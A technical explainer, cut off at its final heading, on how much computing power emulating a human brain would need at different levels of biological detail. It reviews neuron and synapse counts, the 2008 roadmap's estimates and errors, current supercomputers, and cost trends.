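# Compute cost of emulating a human brain at different levels of biological detail

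## What is being counted when someone estimates the cost of emulating a brain?

Whole brain emulation is a proposal to scan a brain in fine detail and run a software model of it that behaves as the original would. The computing required depends mainly on how much biological detail the model includes, and published estimates range from about 10^15 to about 10^43 arithmetic operations per second of brain time. These estimates would matter for a machine used to predict people, because running a copy of someone is one way to find out what that person will do, but it makes sense only if no method that needs less computing predicts as well.

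### Neurons and synapses, and how many there are

A neuron is a cell that specialises in sending and receiving signals. Its dendrites, a tree of fine branches, take signals in, and a single long fibre, the axon, carries them out. Pumps in the cell's membrane keep ions (charged atoms) at different concentrations inside and outside, which creates a voltage across the membrane. Ion channels are proteins in the membrane that let particular ions through when open. Once the voltage reaches a threshold, a set of these channels opens and the voltage briefly jumps. This jump, called a spike, travels down the axon to the synapses, the junctions with other cells, where it can trigger the release of chemicals that slightly raise or lower the receiving cell's voltage. Modellers often represent the size of this change with one number, the synaptic weight, which changes with the history of activity in both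 cells.

Neuromodulators are chemicals that neurons release to influence whole groups of cells at once. Carlsmith's 2020 report for the funder then named Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, lists them among several kinds of signalling that the basic story leaves out. The list also includes gap junctions, which pass current directly between neurons, and glia, non-neuronal cells that are about as numerous as neurons and may do more than maintenance. Any estimate of the computation needed to emulate a brain covers some subset of the brain's signalling.

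The standard count of human neurons is 86 billion, with about 69 billion in the cerebellum and 16 billion in the cerebral cortex. It comes from four brains, all from men between 50 and 71. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, calculated that four brains are only enough to place the male average between 73 and 99 billion. A second count with the same method, on five women between 71 and 84, gave 61 to 73 billion, and nobody has a clear explanation for the difference. Lent (2025), in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, defended the usual figure, although his own group had made the lower count. The dispute hardly matters for cost estimates, because the whole range spans less than a factor of two.

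Synapses are harder to count. Writers usually quote 10^14 to 10^15, but AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, found that one common source for this range gives no derivation. It also found an apparent error in Wikipedia's figure of 7 × 10^14. Tissue studies suggest that the neocortex (the brain's folded outer sheet) has about 20 billion neurons with 7,000 synapses each, or 1.4 × 10^14 synapses in total. Wikipedia had applied the 7,000 to all 10^11 neurons in the brain, most of which are small cerebellar cells with only a handful of synapses. AI Impacts scaled up the neocortical count, using the neocortex's share of brain volume and of energy use, and got 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 for the whole brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives 1.64 × 10^14, plus or minus 17%, as the most precise figure for the neocortex and leaves the whole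 brain at 10^14 to 10^15.

Imaging has not settled how many synapses the human cortex contains. In about one cubic millimetre of human temporal cortex, the largest piece yet imaged finely enough for a dense map, software found 150 million synapses. *Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex* assumes 660 million per cubic millimetre throughout the cortex, over four times as many. Part of the gap could come from synapses the software missed, or from peculiarities of the sample, which came from a single epilepsy operation. Counting errors can also change the total by a factor of two. *On human nanoscale synaptome* multiplies the number of neurons by the number of synapses per neuron, then halves the result to avoid counting each synapse twice, once at each end. This is correct only if the per-neuron figure includes both incoming and outgoing connections.

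This uncertainty carries over directly into the compute estimate. The simplest estimates multiply the number of elements in the model by the number of updates each needs per simulated second and the number of operations per update. A program that updates each synapse every 0.1 milliseconds, a typical time step, performs 10^18 updates per simulated second for 10^14 synapses and 10^19 for 10^15. These figures still have to be multiplied by the number of operations per update.

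### Simulation, emulation and the eleven levels

In *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), Sandberg and Bostrom drew the distinction between simulation and emulation that Zanichelli and colleagues still use. Suppose a system has state x(t) at time t, receives input I and produces output O. Its state changes by a rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and its output is O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system, with state X and rules F and G, simulates the first if, starting from nearly the same state and receiving the same inputs, it produces the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the first if it also produces those outputs by the same internal steps, meaning that F is the same rule as f, up to a one-to-one relabelling of the states.

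Taken strictly, this would rule out emulating a brain. In a chaotic system, tiny differences grow until two runs diverge, and even three neurons can behave chaotically. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a less strict test, in which the model's errors need only be smaller than the brain's own noise.

Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference between simulation and emulation with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model can reproduce the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will probably produce a plausible invention. An emulation would find the memory trace or report that there was none. They argue that a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. Prediction requires only the right outputs, so a simulation would be enough if it kept working in situations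 unlike those it had learned from. The diary argument gives a reason to doubt that it would, though it is a thought experiment about one narrow source of data.

Zanichelli and colleagues also require a minimum of biological detail before they call a model an emulation. The web edition, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, requires nearly all the neurons, an accurate synapse-by-synapse wiring diagram (a connectome), a diversity of cell types, and dynamics at the timescale of spikes. The neurons may be as simple as point neurons, which have no spatial shape and just sum their inputs and fire at a threshold.

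Estimates also differ in their target. Carlsmith asks how much computation would be enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, by whatever method. He thinks 10^15 operations per second would more likely than not be enough, given the right software. We can infer little from that figure about how much computation it would take to emulate a particular person. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish an emulation that shows the full range of normal human behaviour from one whose activity resembles one individual's brain more than any other brain. Predicting a particular person's behaviour by emulation would require the second kind.

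The roadmap sorts models into eleven levels of detail, adapted from a scheme by the neuroscientist John Fiala. From level 4 onwards, each level includes everything in the one before it.

| Level | Name | What it brings in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computational module | High-level representations of information and its processing, as in classic AI |
| 2 | Brain region connectivity | Brain areas as functional modules, with the links typical of the species |
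| 3 | Analog network population model | Populations of neurons and their connections, with activity averaged over time |
| 4 | Spiking neural network | Spikes, firing properties and changing synaptic states |
| 5 | Electrophysiology | Ion channels, ion concentrations, currents, voltages and modulation states |
| 6 | Metabolome | Concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters in each compartment |
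| 7 | Proteome | Concentrations of proteins and levels of gene expression |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | How proteins fit together into larger units |
| 9 | Distribution of complexes | Where those units sit, and the cell's internal geometry |
| 10 | Stochastic behaviour of single molecules | The position of each molecule, or a mechanical model of all of them |
| 11 | Quantum | Quantum interactions within and between molecules |

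Point neurons belong to level 4. Compartment models, which divide a neuron into connected pieces, each with its own voltage and ion channels, belong to level 5. Higher levels require steeply more computation but less understanding. A level 10 model needs a huge list of simple facts about which molecule is where, along with well-understood mechanics. A level 1 model needs much less data, but the data are the contents of mental processes, and its builders have to know what each part of the brain computes.

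Whether a model can safely stop at some level depends on scale separation, which means that behavior at that level can be predicted without tracking the smaller scales. In a laser, vast numbers of atoms interact with light, but a physicist can predict the laser from equations for the growth and decay of the different modes of light, without tracking any atom. Turbulent fluid lacks this separation, so predicting the large-scale flow requires computing the small scale too. A digital computer has it, so an emulator can work with bits and ignore the currents that carry them.

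Sandberg and Bostrom assume that somewhere between the atom and the whole brain there is at least one cut-off, a scale below which the details can be simplified. One candidate is the synapse, where a simple rule for signals and strengths might replace the chemistry. Another is the point where concentrations could replace individual molecules. They think it less likely that small columns of cortex could stand in for their individual neurons. There is some evidence that the brain instead behaves like a turbulent fluid, in which small disturbances can have large effects. Experimenters have swayed an animal's sensory decisions by stimulating single neurons, though this doesn't show that such small disturbances usually change behaviour. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that whole brain emulation would be infeasible if there were no cut-off.

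### Arithmetic, memory and communication

Most estimates are given in FLOP/s, the number of floating-point operations a machine performs per second. A floating-point operation is a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers. Running a brain model also requires memory to hold the state of every neuron and synapse, and communication to carry each spike to the receiving neurons, whose states may be stored on other chips.

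Carlsmith assumes that there is enough memory and communication to keep all the arithmetic units in use, and warns that his figures therefore don't show which actual computers would suffice. A program can also do more computation to reduce the memory it needs. Eugene Izhikevich, who ran an early large brain simulation, lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed to store its synaptic weights, so he had the program regenerate the anatomy at every time step. Some of the operations he counted were therefore needed only because he was short of memory.

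Moving data, more than arithmetic, now limits mammal-sized brain models, because chips' arithmetic speed has grown faster than the bandwidth of memory and of links between chips. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, peak FLOP/s has grown about threefold every two years, memory bandwidth 1.6-fold and link bandwidth 1.4-fold. Over two decades, those rates compound to factors of roughly 59,000, 110 and 29.

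Another weakness of FLOP/s as a unit is that it measures a machine's speed without showing how long the machine takes to simulate a second of brain activity. Suppose a computer sustains 10^16 FLOP/s while running a brain model and takes 100 seconds to simulate one second. Its slowdown factor is 100, so the model requires 10^16 × 100 = 10^18 operations per simulated second. A reader who saw only the machine's speed would underestimate this by a factor of 100. Such an error is realistic, since human-scale runs have had slowdown factors from about 65 to several hundred. Operations per simulated second (sustained FLOP/s times slowdown factor) is a fairer unit because it stays the same when the same program runs on a machine twice as fast.

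That formula uses sustained performance, which is the rate a machine achieves on a given program and depends heavily on the program. Peak performance is the rate it would achieve if every arithmetic unit worked all the time.

### The machines of 2026

The fastest computer on the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers, is LineShine in Shenzhen. Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) gives its November scores on two tests. It sustains 2.198 exaFLOP/s (about 2.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s) on High Performance Linpack, which solves a large dense system of equations and suits such machines well. It sustains 0.022 exaFLOP/s on HPCG, which uses scattered data and moves much more of it per operation. Its theoretical peak is 2.736 exaFLOP/s.

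El Capitan, at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, shows the same pattern. Scientific American's *China's LineShine supercomputer tops global rankings* puts its peak at 2.821 exaFLOP/s, slightly above LineShine's, and its Linpack score at 1.809 exaFLOP/s. On HPCG it reaches 0.017 exaFLOP/s, according to TOP500's *HPCG* (2026). Each neuron in a brain model connects to a few thousand scattered others, so the model probably resembles HPCG more than Linpack. If a model used all of LineShine and ran 100 times slower than real time, the peak would imply 2.7 × 10^20 operations per simulated second, while the HPCG rate would imply 2.2 × 10^18.

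All these scores are for 64-bit arithmetic, which keeps about sixteen significant digits. AI chips mostly use 16-bit formats, which keep as few as three digits and run much faster. Colossus, a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips that xAI assembled in 2024, has a theoretical 16-bit peak above 100 exaFLOP/s, dozens of times LineShine's 64-bit peak. Such clusters rarely appear in the TOP500. SoftBank's CHIE-4, which has been tested both ways, reached 3.3 exaFLOP/s in mixed precision in November 2025, according to StorageNewsletter, but was not among the four machines that then exceeded one exaFLOP/s in 64-bit. Zanichelli and colleagues assume 16-bit operations in their estimates, so comparing those estimates with Linpack scores makes brains look harder to run than comparing them with AI clusters does.

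Landauer's principle sets a physical minimum for the energy used in computing. Erasing one bit of information at temperature T releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature (near 300 kelvin), that is about 3 × 10^-21 joules. The supercomputer LineShine draws 42.2 megawatts, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026), or about 2 × 10^-11 joules per Linpack operation. That is nearly seven billion times the minimum for erasing one bit, but a floating-point operation on ordinary hardware erases many bits, so the room for improvement is smaller.

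## What did the 2008 roadmap estimate for each level?

Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing power required for eight of their eleven levels, from 10^15 FLOP/s for populations of neurons to 10^43 FLOP/s for individual molecules. They calculated each estimate by multiplying the number of elements, the operations per update and the updates per second. They assumed that the model runs in real time, so each estimate is also the number of operations per simulated second. They estimated memory by multiplying the number of stored items by the bytes each one takes.

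| Level | Elements | FLOP per element | Steps per second | Published total (FLOP/s) | Product of the inputs | Memory (terabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Population model | 10^13 connections | 1 | 10^2 | 10^15 | 10^15 | 50 |
| 4 Spiking network | 10^15 connections | 10 | 10^3 | 10^18 | 10^19 | 8,000 |
| 5 Electrophysiology | 10^15 compartments with 10 variables each | 10^3 "per ms" | 10^4 | 10^22 | 10^21 or 10^22 | 10,000 |
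| 6 Metabolome | 10^18 concentrations | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^25 | 10^25 | 10^6 |
| 7 Proteome | 10^19 concentrations | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^7 |
| 8 Protein complexes | 10^20 protein states | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^27 | 10^27 | 10^8 |
| 9 Distribution of complexes | 10^21 states and locations | 10^3 | 10^6 | 10^30 | 10^30 | 10^9 |
| 10 Single molecules | 10^25 molecules | 10^3 | 10^15 | 10^43 | 10^43 | 3.1 × 10^14 |

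Levels 1, 2 and 11 have question marks in place of a processing figure. At level 11, the elements would be quantum bits.

### Where the inputs come from

The 10^15 connections at level 4 come from 10^11 neurons with 10^4 synapses each, which is three to six times the whole-brain count that AI Impacts derived from tissue studies. The time step is one millisecond, which is coarse by the roadmap's own standard, since Sandberg and Bostrom argue elsewhere that capturing spike timing probably takes a resolution finer than 0.4 to 1.4 milliseconds. They don't explain the ten operations per connection. The figure is similar to those in a comparison of neuron models that Izhikevich published in 2004, in which an integrate-and-fire neuron takes 5 operations per simulated millisecond and his own simple model takes 13. But his figures are per neuron and leave out synapses, while the roadmap's ten operations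 are for each synapse.

The elements at level 5 are compartments, which modellers usually make short enough that the voltage changes by only about 5% along each one. Compartments can be 100 to 200 micrometres long on an unbranched stretch of dendrite, but in a bushy neuron the branch points limit them to 10 micrometres or less. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore use the number of synapses as a rough estimate of the number of compartments. The operation count per compartment again comes from Izhikevich, who counted 1,200 operations per millisecond for the Hodgkin-Huxley equations, the standard description of how ion channels open and close to produce a spike. Ion channels open in about 0.1 milliseconds, so the estimate uses 10^4 time steps per second.

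The next levels add chemistry to each compartment: 100 metabolites at level 6, 1,000 proteins and metabolites at level 7, ten states for every protein at level 8, and 100 states or locations at level 9. All four keep the figure of 10^3 operations, but it now applies to a single concentration or state, whereas at level 5 it covered a whole compartment with its ion channels. The roadmap gives no reason for the change. Level 10 shortens the time step to a femtosecond (10^-15 seconds). Its estimate is thirteen orders of magnitude higher than level 9's, and the shorter step accounts for nine of them.

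Sandberg and Bostrom call all these figures order-of-magnitude estimates and "quite debatable".

### Checking the multiplication

In two rows of the processing table, the inputs do not multiply to the published total. At level 4, 10^15 connections times 10 operations times 10^3 steps is 10^19, ten times the published 10^18. The published figure may still be closer to the truth, since a count of 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses would give 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^18.

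At level 5, the label "per ms" doesn't match the published total. 10^3 operations per millisecond is 10^6 per second for each compartment, or 10^21 per second for the whole brain. The number of time steps doesn't affect this total, because the count per millisecond already includes them. The published 10^22 follows only if each compartment takes 10^3 operations at every 0.1-millisecond step. Izhikevich's figure was per millisecond, so 10^21 is the better reading.

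One early simulation gives a rough check. In 2006 a group ran 22 million neurons, each with six compartments, on an IBM Blue Gene machine with a nominal speed of 11.5 × 10^12 FLOP/s. The network had 11 billion synapses, which took most of the work, and one second of activity took 5,942 seconds to compute. That makes at most 6.8 × 10^16 operations, or about 6 million per synapse. Scaled up to 10^15 synapses, the total is 6 × 10^21. Computers rarely sustain their nominal speed, so the true cost was probably lower, which again favours 10^21. (Sandberg and Bostrom give the cost of this run as 1,045 FLOPS per synapse. That is the machine's speed divided by the number of synapses, without the slowdown factor, and it understates the operations per simulated second almost 6,000-fold.)

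The multiplication for levels 6 to 9 is correct, but it starts from 10^16 compartments, while level 5 has 10^15. The 10^16 seems to be level 5's number of state variables, mislabeled as compartments. Starting from 10^15 compartments would cut the compute estimate for each of these four levels by a factor of ten.

The largest errors are in an appendix that collects estimates by other people and adds one of the roadmap's own, for 10^11 neurons with 10^4 Hodgkin-Huxley compartments each. This estimate multiplies 10^15 compartments by 1,200 and gets 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s, but the 1,200 is operations per millisecond, not per second. The corrected figure is 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP/s. For memory, each compartment has four variables and ten parameters of one byte each, so the total should be 1.4 × 10^16 bytes, or 1.12 × 10^17 bits. The appendix gives 1.12 × 10^28 bits, which is too high by a factor of 10^11.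 That is exactly the number of neurons, so the calculation most likely counted them twice. The result is more than four times the memory that level 10 would need to record the position and velocity of every molecule in the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues repeat it as the top of the roadmap's range for storage, while their top figure for processing, 10^30, leaves out level 10.

Most of these errors matter little because the estimates span 28 orders of magnitude, but two affect the comparison between levels 4 and 5, which matters to anyone deciding whether to model the extra biology. In the published table, adding ion channels and dendrites to a spiking network multiplies the compute required by 10,000. Multiplying out the inputs and taking "per ms" literally gives a factor of only 100. The appendix instead makes the gap look too small. A reader who compared its 1.2 × 10^18 with the table's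 10^18 for level 4 would conclude that ion channels add almost nothing to the compute required.

The memory error makes a feasible requirement look impossible. El Capitan has about 5.4 petabytes of fast memory, so the corrected 14 petabytes would fit in three such machines, while the uncorrected figure would require about 260 billion.

### The workshop poll

The roadmap grew out of a workshop in Oxford in May 2007, where participants answered an informal poll about what resolution whole brain emulation would require. The consensus appeared to be levels 4 to 6. Two participants were more optimistic about models with less detail. Two others thought that elements of levels 8 and 9 might be necessary at first, but that a mature emulation could run mostly at levels 4 and 5 once people understood the basics.

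John Fiala, a participant whose scheme the roadmap adapted for its eleven levels, believed a model needs at least level 4 to capture what is specific to one brain. He thought it would probably need level 6 or deeper to capture everything that ion channels, signalling molecules inside the cell, changes in proteins and the randomness of synapses contribute to computation. Other participants thought capturing individual properties required at least level 5.

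This poll records what a small group of interested people found plausible in 2007. Sandberg and Bostrom thank thirteen participants by name, including an economist, several philosophers, and specialists in brain imaging and modelling. They don't publish the wording of the question or a count of the answers. People who thought emulation hopeless had little reason to attend, and nobody there could point to an experiment in which a brain model had worked at one level and failed at the level above. Even if the consensus is right, it doesn't narrow the cost much, since levels 4 to 6 run from 10^18 to 10^25 FLOP/s. The roadmap concentrates on those three levels because of the consensus, which Sandberg later built into a forecasting model.

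### Older estimates, and why they differ

The same appendix lists more than a dozen earlier estimates, and assigns most of them to a level.

| Author | Basis | Operations per second | Roadmap's own figure at that level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merkle (1989) | Retina, scaled up | 10^12 to 10^14 | 10^15 (level 3) |
| Moravec (1988 to 1999) | Retina, scaled up | 10^14 | 10^15 (level 3) |
| Merkle (1989) | Energy per nerve signal | 2 × 10^15 | none |
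| Kurzweil (1999) | Connections and their rate of use | 2 × 10^16 | 10^18 (level 4) |
| Thagard (2002) | Protein molecules | 10^23 | 10^27 (level 8) |
| Tuszynski (2006) | Microtubule states | 10^28 | 10^43 (level 10) |

The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated how many computer instructions it takes to do the retina's job, such as detecting edges and motion, and scaled the answer up to the whole brain. He got 10^8 MIPS (million instructions per second), and the computer scientist Ralph Merkle used the same approach. Their estimates are low because, like Carlsmith's 10^15, they are for efficient software that gets the same result without modeling what the cells do. Moravec and Merkle also assume that the rest of the brain does about as much useful work for its size as the retina does.

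Merkle's other estimate is based on energy. A nerve signal travelling down an insulated axon has to be renewed at regular gaps in the insulation, called nodes of Ranvier, and each renewal uses energy. The brain's energy supply therefore limits how many renewals can happen per second. Merkle put the limit at about 2 × 10^15, within a range of 10^13 to 10^16. This limit applies to the brain's own signalling, but a program that imitates the signalling may need many operations for each renewal, or may update synapses while they are inactive.

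This second possibility explains most of the gap between the inventor Ray Kurzweil's estimate and the roadmap's. Kurzweil multiplied 10^11 neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. The roadmap's inputs for level 4 have ten times as many connections and 10^4 operations per second for each, fifty times Kurzweil's rate. They therefore give 10^19 operations per second, 500 times his estimate.

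The two highest estimates use molecules as the basic element. Paul Thagard, a philosopher, argued that proteins also compute, and there may be 10^17 of them. His total of 10^23 operations per second allows each protein a million. Jack Tuszynski, a physicist, treated the building blocks of microtubules, the protein tubes that help give a cell its shape, as bits and assumed that each one switches every nanosecond. His 8 × 10^19 bits would give 8 × 10^28 operations per second, although the appendix lists 10^28. An emulation would need this much computation only if behaviour depended on what each of these molecules does, and counting the molecules gives no evidence that it does.

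At least one entry in the list is wrong. The entry for an author named Seitz has inputs of 50 to 200 billion neurons, 20,000 shared synapses per neuron and a firing rate of 40 per second, and a total of 2 × 10^12 synaptic operations per second. That total is 50 billion times 40, which leaves out the synapses. Including them would raise it at least ten-thousandfold.

The memory estimates differ even more. The psychologist Thomas Landauer (not the physicist behind Landauer's principle) used experiments on how fast people learn to estimate that a person holds about 1.5 × 10^9 bits, less than 200 megabytes. That estimate covers only what a person can be shown to have learned. Level 4 needs over 40 million times as much memory to record the state of every synapse that might have helped store that learning. At the other extreme, one paper gives a figure of 10^8432 bits. Sandberg and Bostrom point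 out that this is far more than physics allows any object the size of a brain to contain.

### The dates, and how they turned out

Sandberg and Bostrom also estimated when $1 million would buy a computer fast enough for each level. Their forecast based on the prices of ordinary computers was 2042 for level 4 and 2068 for level 5. Their more optimistic forecast, based on supercomputers, was 2019 for level 4 and 2033 for level 5.

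The supercomputer dates don't follow from the roadmap's own formula, which gives the speed that one dollar buys in year t as

10.26 × 10^((t − 2008)/3.7) million FLOP/s,

a tenfold improvement every 3.7 years. To get 10^18 FLOP/s for $1 million, a dollar has to buy 10^12 FLOP/s, and the formula gets there in 2026. The published 2019 results from starting with the full speed of Roadrunner, then the world's fastest supercomputer, as though it had cost $1 million. Its price was about $100 million. The roadmap's advice for bigger budgets exposes the mistake. A project with $1 billion is supposed to subtract 11.1 years, which would put level 4 in 2008, but at the prices of 2008 a billion dollars bought only 10^16 FLOP/s.

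Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing, calculates that a dollar spent on AI chips at the end of 2025 bought about 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations per second. This measure multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each number it handles, so in 16-bit arithmetic a million dollars bought about 9 × 10^16 FLOP/s. At that price, the chips to run level 4 in real time would cost $11 million at the published 10^18 FLOP/s, or $114 million at 10^19. Level 5 would cost $11 billion at 10^21 and $114 billion at 10^22. All the AI chips installed in the world have the computing power of more than 15 million Nvidia H100s, according to an Epoch AI estimate that 翁 (2026) reported in *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一*. Together they would reach about 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP/s, enough to run one human brain at level 5 by the published figure of 10^22, but not two.

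These figures are optimistic because they assume that every chip works at its theoretical peak and leave out the servers, networks and electricity. However, a project with only a million dollars could accept a slower model. Each simulated second would take about 11 seconds to run if it required 10^18 operations, and about 114 seconds if it required 10^19.

Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar has grown by about 49% a year since 2023, or tenfold every 5.8 years. The last column below shows when $1 million would buy enough speed if that growth continued. The other two columns show the results of the roadmap's formulas for the same requirements.

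| Requirement (FLOP/s) | Supercomputer formula | Ordinary-computer formula | From 2025 chip prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 (level 4, published) | 2026 | 2042 | 2032 |
| 10^19 (level 4, multiplied out) | 2030 | 2049 | 2038 |
| 10^21 (level 5, "per ms" taken literally) | 2038 | 2062 | 2049 |
| 10^22 (level 5, published) | 2041 | 2068 | 2055 |

Hardware has ended up between the two forecasts. Supercomputers fell far behind the roadmap's trend, which implies about 350 petaFLOP/s (a petaFLOP/s is 10^15 FLOP/s) for the world's 500th-fastest machine in 2026. 翁 reports 2.857 petaFLOP/s for that rank on the November list. Zanichelli and colleagues put the typical cost of a leading supercomputer at $600 million. At that price, El Capitan delivers about 3 × 10^15 FLOP/s per million dollars in 64-bit arithmetic, about 250 times less than the formula predicts for 2026.

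Graphics chips accounted for much of the difference. A chart by Ponce, which uses the same kind of data as Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), shows the best of them improving from about 5 × 10^8 FLOP/s per dollar in 2008 to over 5 × 10^10 in 2022. This hundredfold gain was a little slower than the roadmap's cautious projection for ordinary computers, but graphics chips were about 150 times above that projection in 2008 and still almost 100 times above it in 2022. Sandberg and Bostrom mention in a footnote that cheap graphics hardware might improve matters by several orders of magnitude if brain models could run on it, but they did not factor this into their estimated dates.

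The roadmap's memory estimates were also too optimistic. It dates storage separately, and gives 2019 as the year when $1 million would buy enough for either level 4 or level 5. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that processing speed was the more serious problem, but memory now looks scarcer on the kind of machine that could do the arithmetic. A million dollars' worth of El Capitan includes about 9 terabytes of fast memory, while level 4 needs 8,000. Slower memory costs less, but a program that updates every synapse a thousand times per simulated second has to read most of its memory just as often.

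The roadmap concluded that a human emulation should be possible before mid-century if level 5 is enough. Considering only computing speed, this has held up reasonably well for a large project. At the growth rate that Epoch AI reports, $1 billion would buy hardware with a peak speed of 10^22 FLOP/s around 2038.

### From a list of levels to a distribution

In a later working paper, *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, Sandberg (2014) tried to replace the separate dates for each level with a single probability distribution. He simulated 100,000 possible futures. For each one, he drew the required level at random, centred on detailed electrophysiology with a spread of one level, and took the processing demand from the roadmap's table. He also drew a budget between $1 million and $1 billion, a path for computer prices, and dates for success in scanning and in neuroscience. Emulation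 arrives when hardware, scanning and neuroscience are all ready.

The median arrival date was 2064, and in half of the successful futures the date fell between 2053 and 2080. Only 2.4% came before 2040. Hardware was the last obstacle in 56% of cases, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. In a fifth of all futures, computers never became good enough, because Sandberg assumed that progress would eventually level off.

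The median date depends heavily on the curve for computer prices. A different historical dataset moved it only to 2059, but raised to 51% the share of futures in which hardware never sufficed. Replacing the levelling-off curve with steady exponential growth moved the median to 2115, because a single exponential fitted to the whole historical record is slower than the improvement since 2000 and so delays the date when computers are fast enough.

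There may also be a units error. Sandberg writes that emulation is unlikely to be feasible if it needs more than 10^27 MIPS, which he describes as roughly the proteome level, but the roadmap estimates that level at 10^26 operations per second, or 10^20 MIPS. If the program also treated the roadmap's FLOP/s figures as MIPS, its hardware requirements were a million times too high and its predicted dates were too late.

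Sandberg based his distribution for the required level of detail on the consensus at the 2007 workshop, so it isn't independent evidence either. He describes the model as largely a combination of his own guesses, useful for seeing how different assumptions change the result. It improves on the roadmap's dates mainly by treating the necessary level of detail as unknown and including that uncertainty in the cost estimate.

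## What does it take to run a human-sized network of spiking neurons?

Level 4, the spiking network, is the most detailed level at which anyone has run a model with as many neurons as a human brain. Simulating one second of such a network takes roughly 10^16 arithmetic operations, which the largest supercomputers could in principle do in real time. Actual runs have been much slower, because the processors spend most of their time waiting for data.

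### The cost of updating neurons and synapses

Most large simulations use the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which treats the cell membrane as a capacitor that leaks charge. Its voltage V follows

C dV/dt = −g (V − V_rest) + I

where C is the membrane's capacitance, g measures how easily charge leaks out, V_rest is the voltage the cell settles at without input, and I is the incoming current, mostly from synapses. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron spikes. The program then resets the voltage and holds it there briefly before the neuron can respond again. Ion channels, dendrites and the shape of the spike are all missing.

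Sandberg and Bostrom take two cost formulas from a 2007 review of simulation software by Romain Brette and colleagues. Suppose a network has N neurons with p synapses each, and each neuron spikes F times per second. Updating a neuron once costs c_U operations, and passing one spike across one synapse costs c_P. A time-driven program updates all neurons at every time step dt, so one simulated second costs

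c_U × N/dt + c_P × F × N × p

An event-driven program leaves a neuron alone until a spike reaches it, then works out in one go how the voltage has changed since the last spike. It also has to keep the waiting spikes in order, which costs c_Q per spike delivered. The total is

(c_U + c_P + c_Q) × F × N × p

An example network has 8.6 × 10^10 neurons and 10^14 synapses. Each neuron spikes once per second, the time step is 0.1 milliseconds, and each neuron or synapse update takes 10 operations. The time-driven formula gives 8.6 × 10^15 operations per simulated second for the neurons and 10^15 for the synapses, or about 10^16 in total. The neuron figure is probably too high, because it is based on 100 operations per neuron per simulated millisecond, while Zanichelli and colleagues give 4 to 40 for this kind of neuron.

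In both formulas, a synapse adds computation only when a spike reaches it. A simpler program might update every synapse at every time step, which would take a thousand times as much compute.

| What the program does | Operations per simulated second |
|---|---|
| Updates neurons and synapses only when spikes arrive | 3 × 10^15 |
| Updates neurons at every step, synapses when spikes arrive | 10^16 |
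| Updates neurons and synapses at every step | 10^19 |

The purely event-driven program needs the least computation here only because the neurons rarely fire. With these numbers, if neurons fired more than about four times per second, it would need more computation than the time-driven program, because each neuron would receive thousands of spikes per second and the program would have to recalculate its voltage for each one.

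Skipping the updates for simple synapses loses no accuracy, because the current from a spike decays along a known curve and the program can calculate it when needed. If all synapses of one type decay at the same rate, the program can keep a single running total for each neuron and add a synapse's weight to it when a spike comes in. Updating at every step is only necessary if something in the synapse changes between spikes in a way that no simple formula captures, as could happen in models where calcium levels drive learning.

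Published figures for level 4 differ largely because some assume that connections are updated at every time step and others only when a spike arrives. With the roadmap's inputs, updating 10^15 connections every millisecond takes 10^19 operations per second. Updating the same connections only when a spike arrives would take about 10^16 if each neuron fires once per second. Kurzweil's estimate of 2 × 10^16 is close to the lower figure.

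### The 2025 estimates

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that emulating a human brain in real time takes about 10^19 FLOP/s and 1 to 3 petabytes of memory. They consider two scenarios. The simpler one has leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, and synapses whose current rises and falls along a fixed curve after each spike. The more complex one, which belongs to level 5, has neurons with five compartments containing Hodgkin-Huxley ion channels, and synapses with a stock of transmitter that runs down with use and then recovers. Both scenarios leave out long-term changes in synaptic strength, so neither model could form new memories.

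The estimate assumes that every neuron and synapse updates every 0.1 milliseconds. Zanichelli and colleagues call this "time-based" simulation. It differs from Brette's similarly named time-driven formula, in which synapses update only when a spike arrives. Zanichelli and colleagues expect event-driven synapses to reduce the computation by several orders of magnitude, even if the complex neurons still update at every step.

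That looks too optimistic for the complex scenario. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a forum post written with help from an AI model, estimates that this scenario needs 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s, 98% of it for synapses. The neurons' 2% is still 2.8 × 10^17 FLOP/s, so eliminating all synapse computation would cut the total only fiftyfold. The post's final estimate, after several further adjustments, is 3 × 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s.

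The 98% share also affects the comparison between levels 4 and 5. Five-compartment neurons add almost nothing to the total computation when a program updates every synapse at every step. If the program instead updates synapses only when spikes arrive, the same neurons need about 30 times as much computation as the whole point-neuron network in the worked example.

### The runs so far

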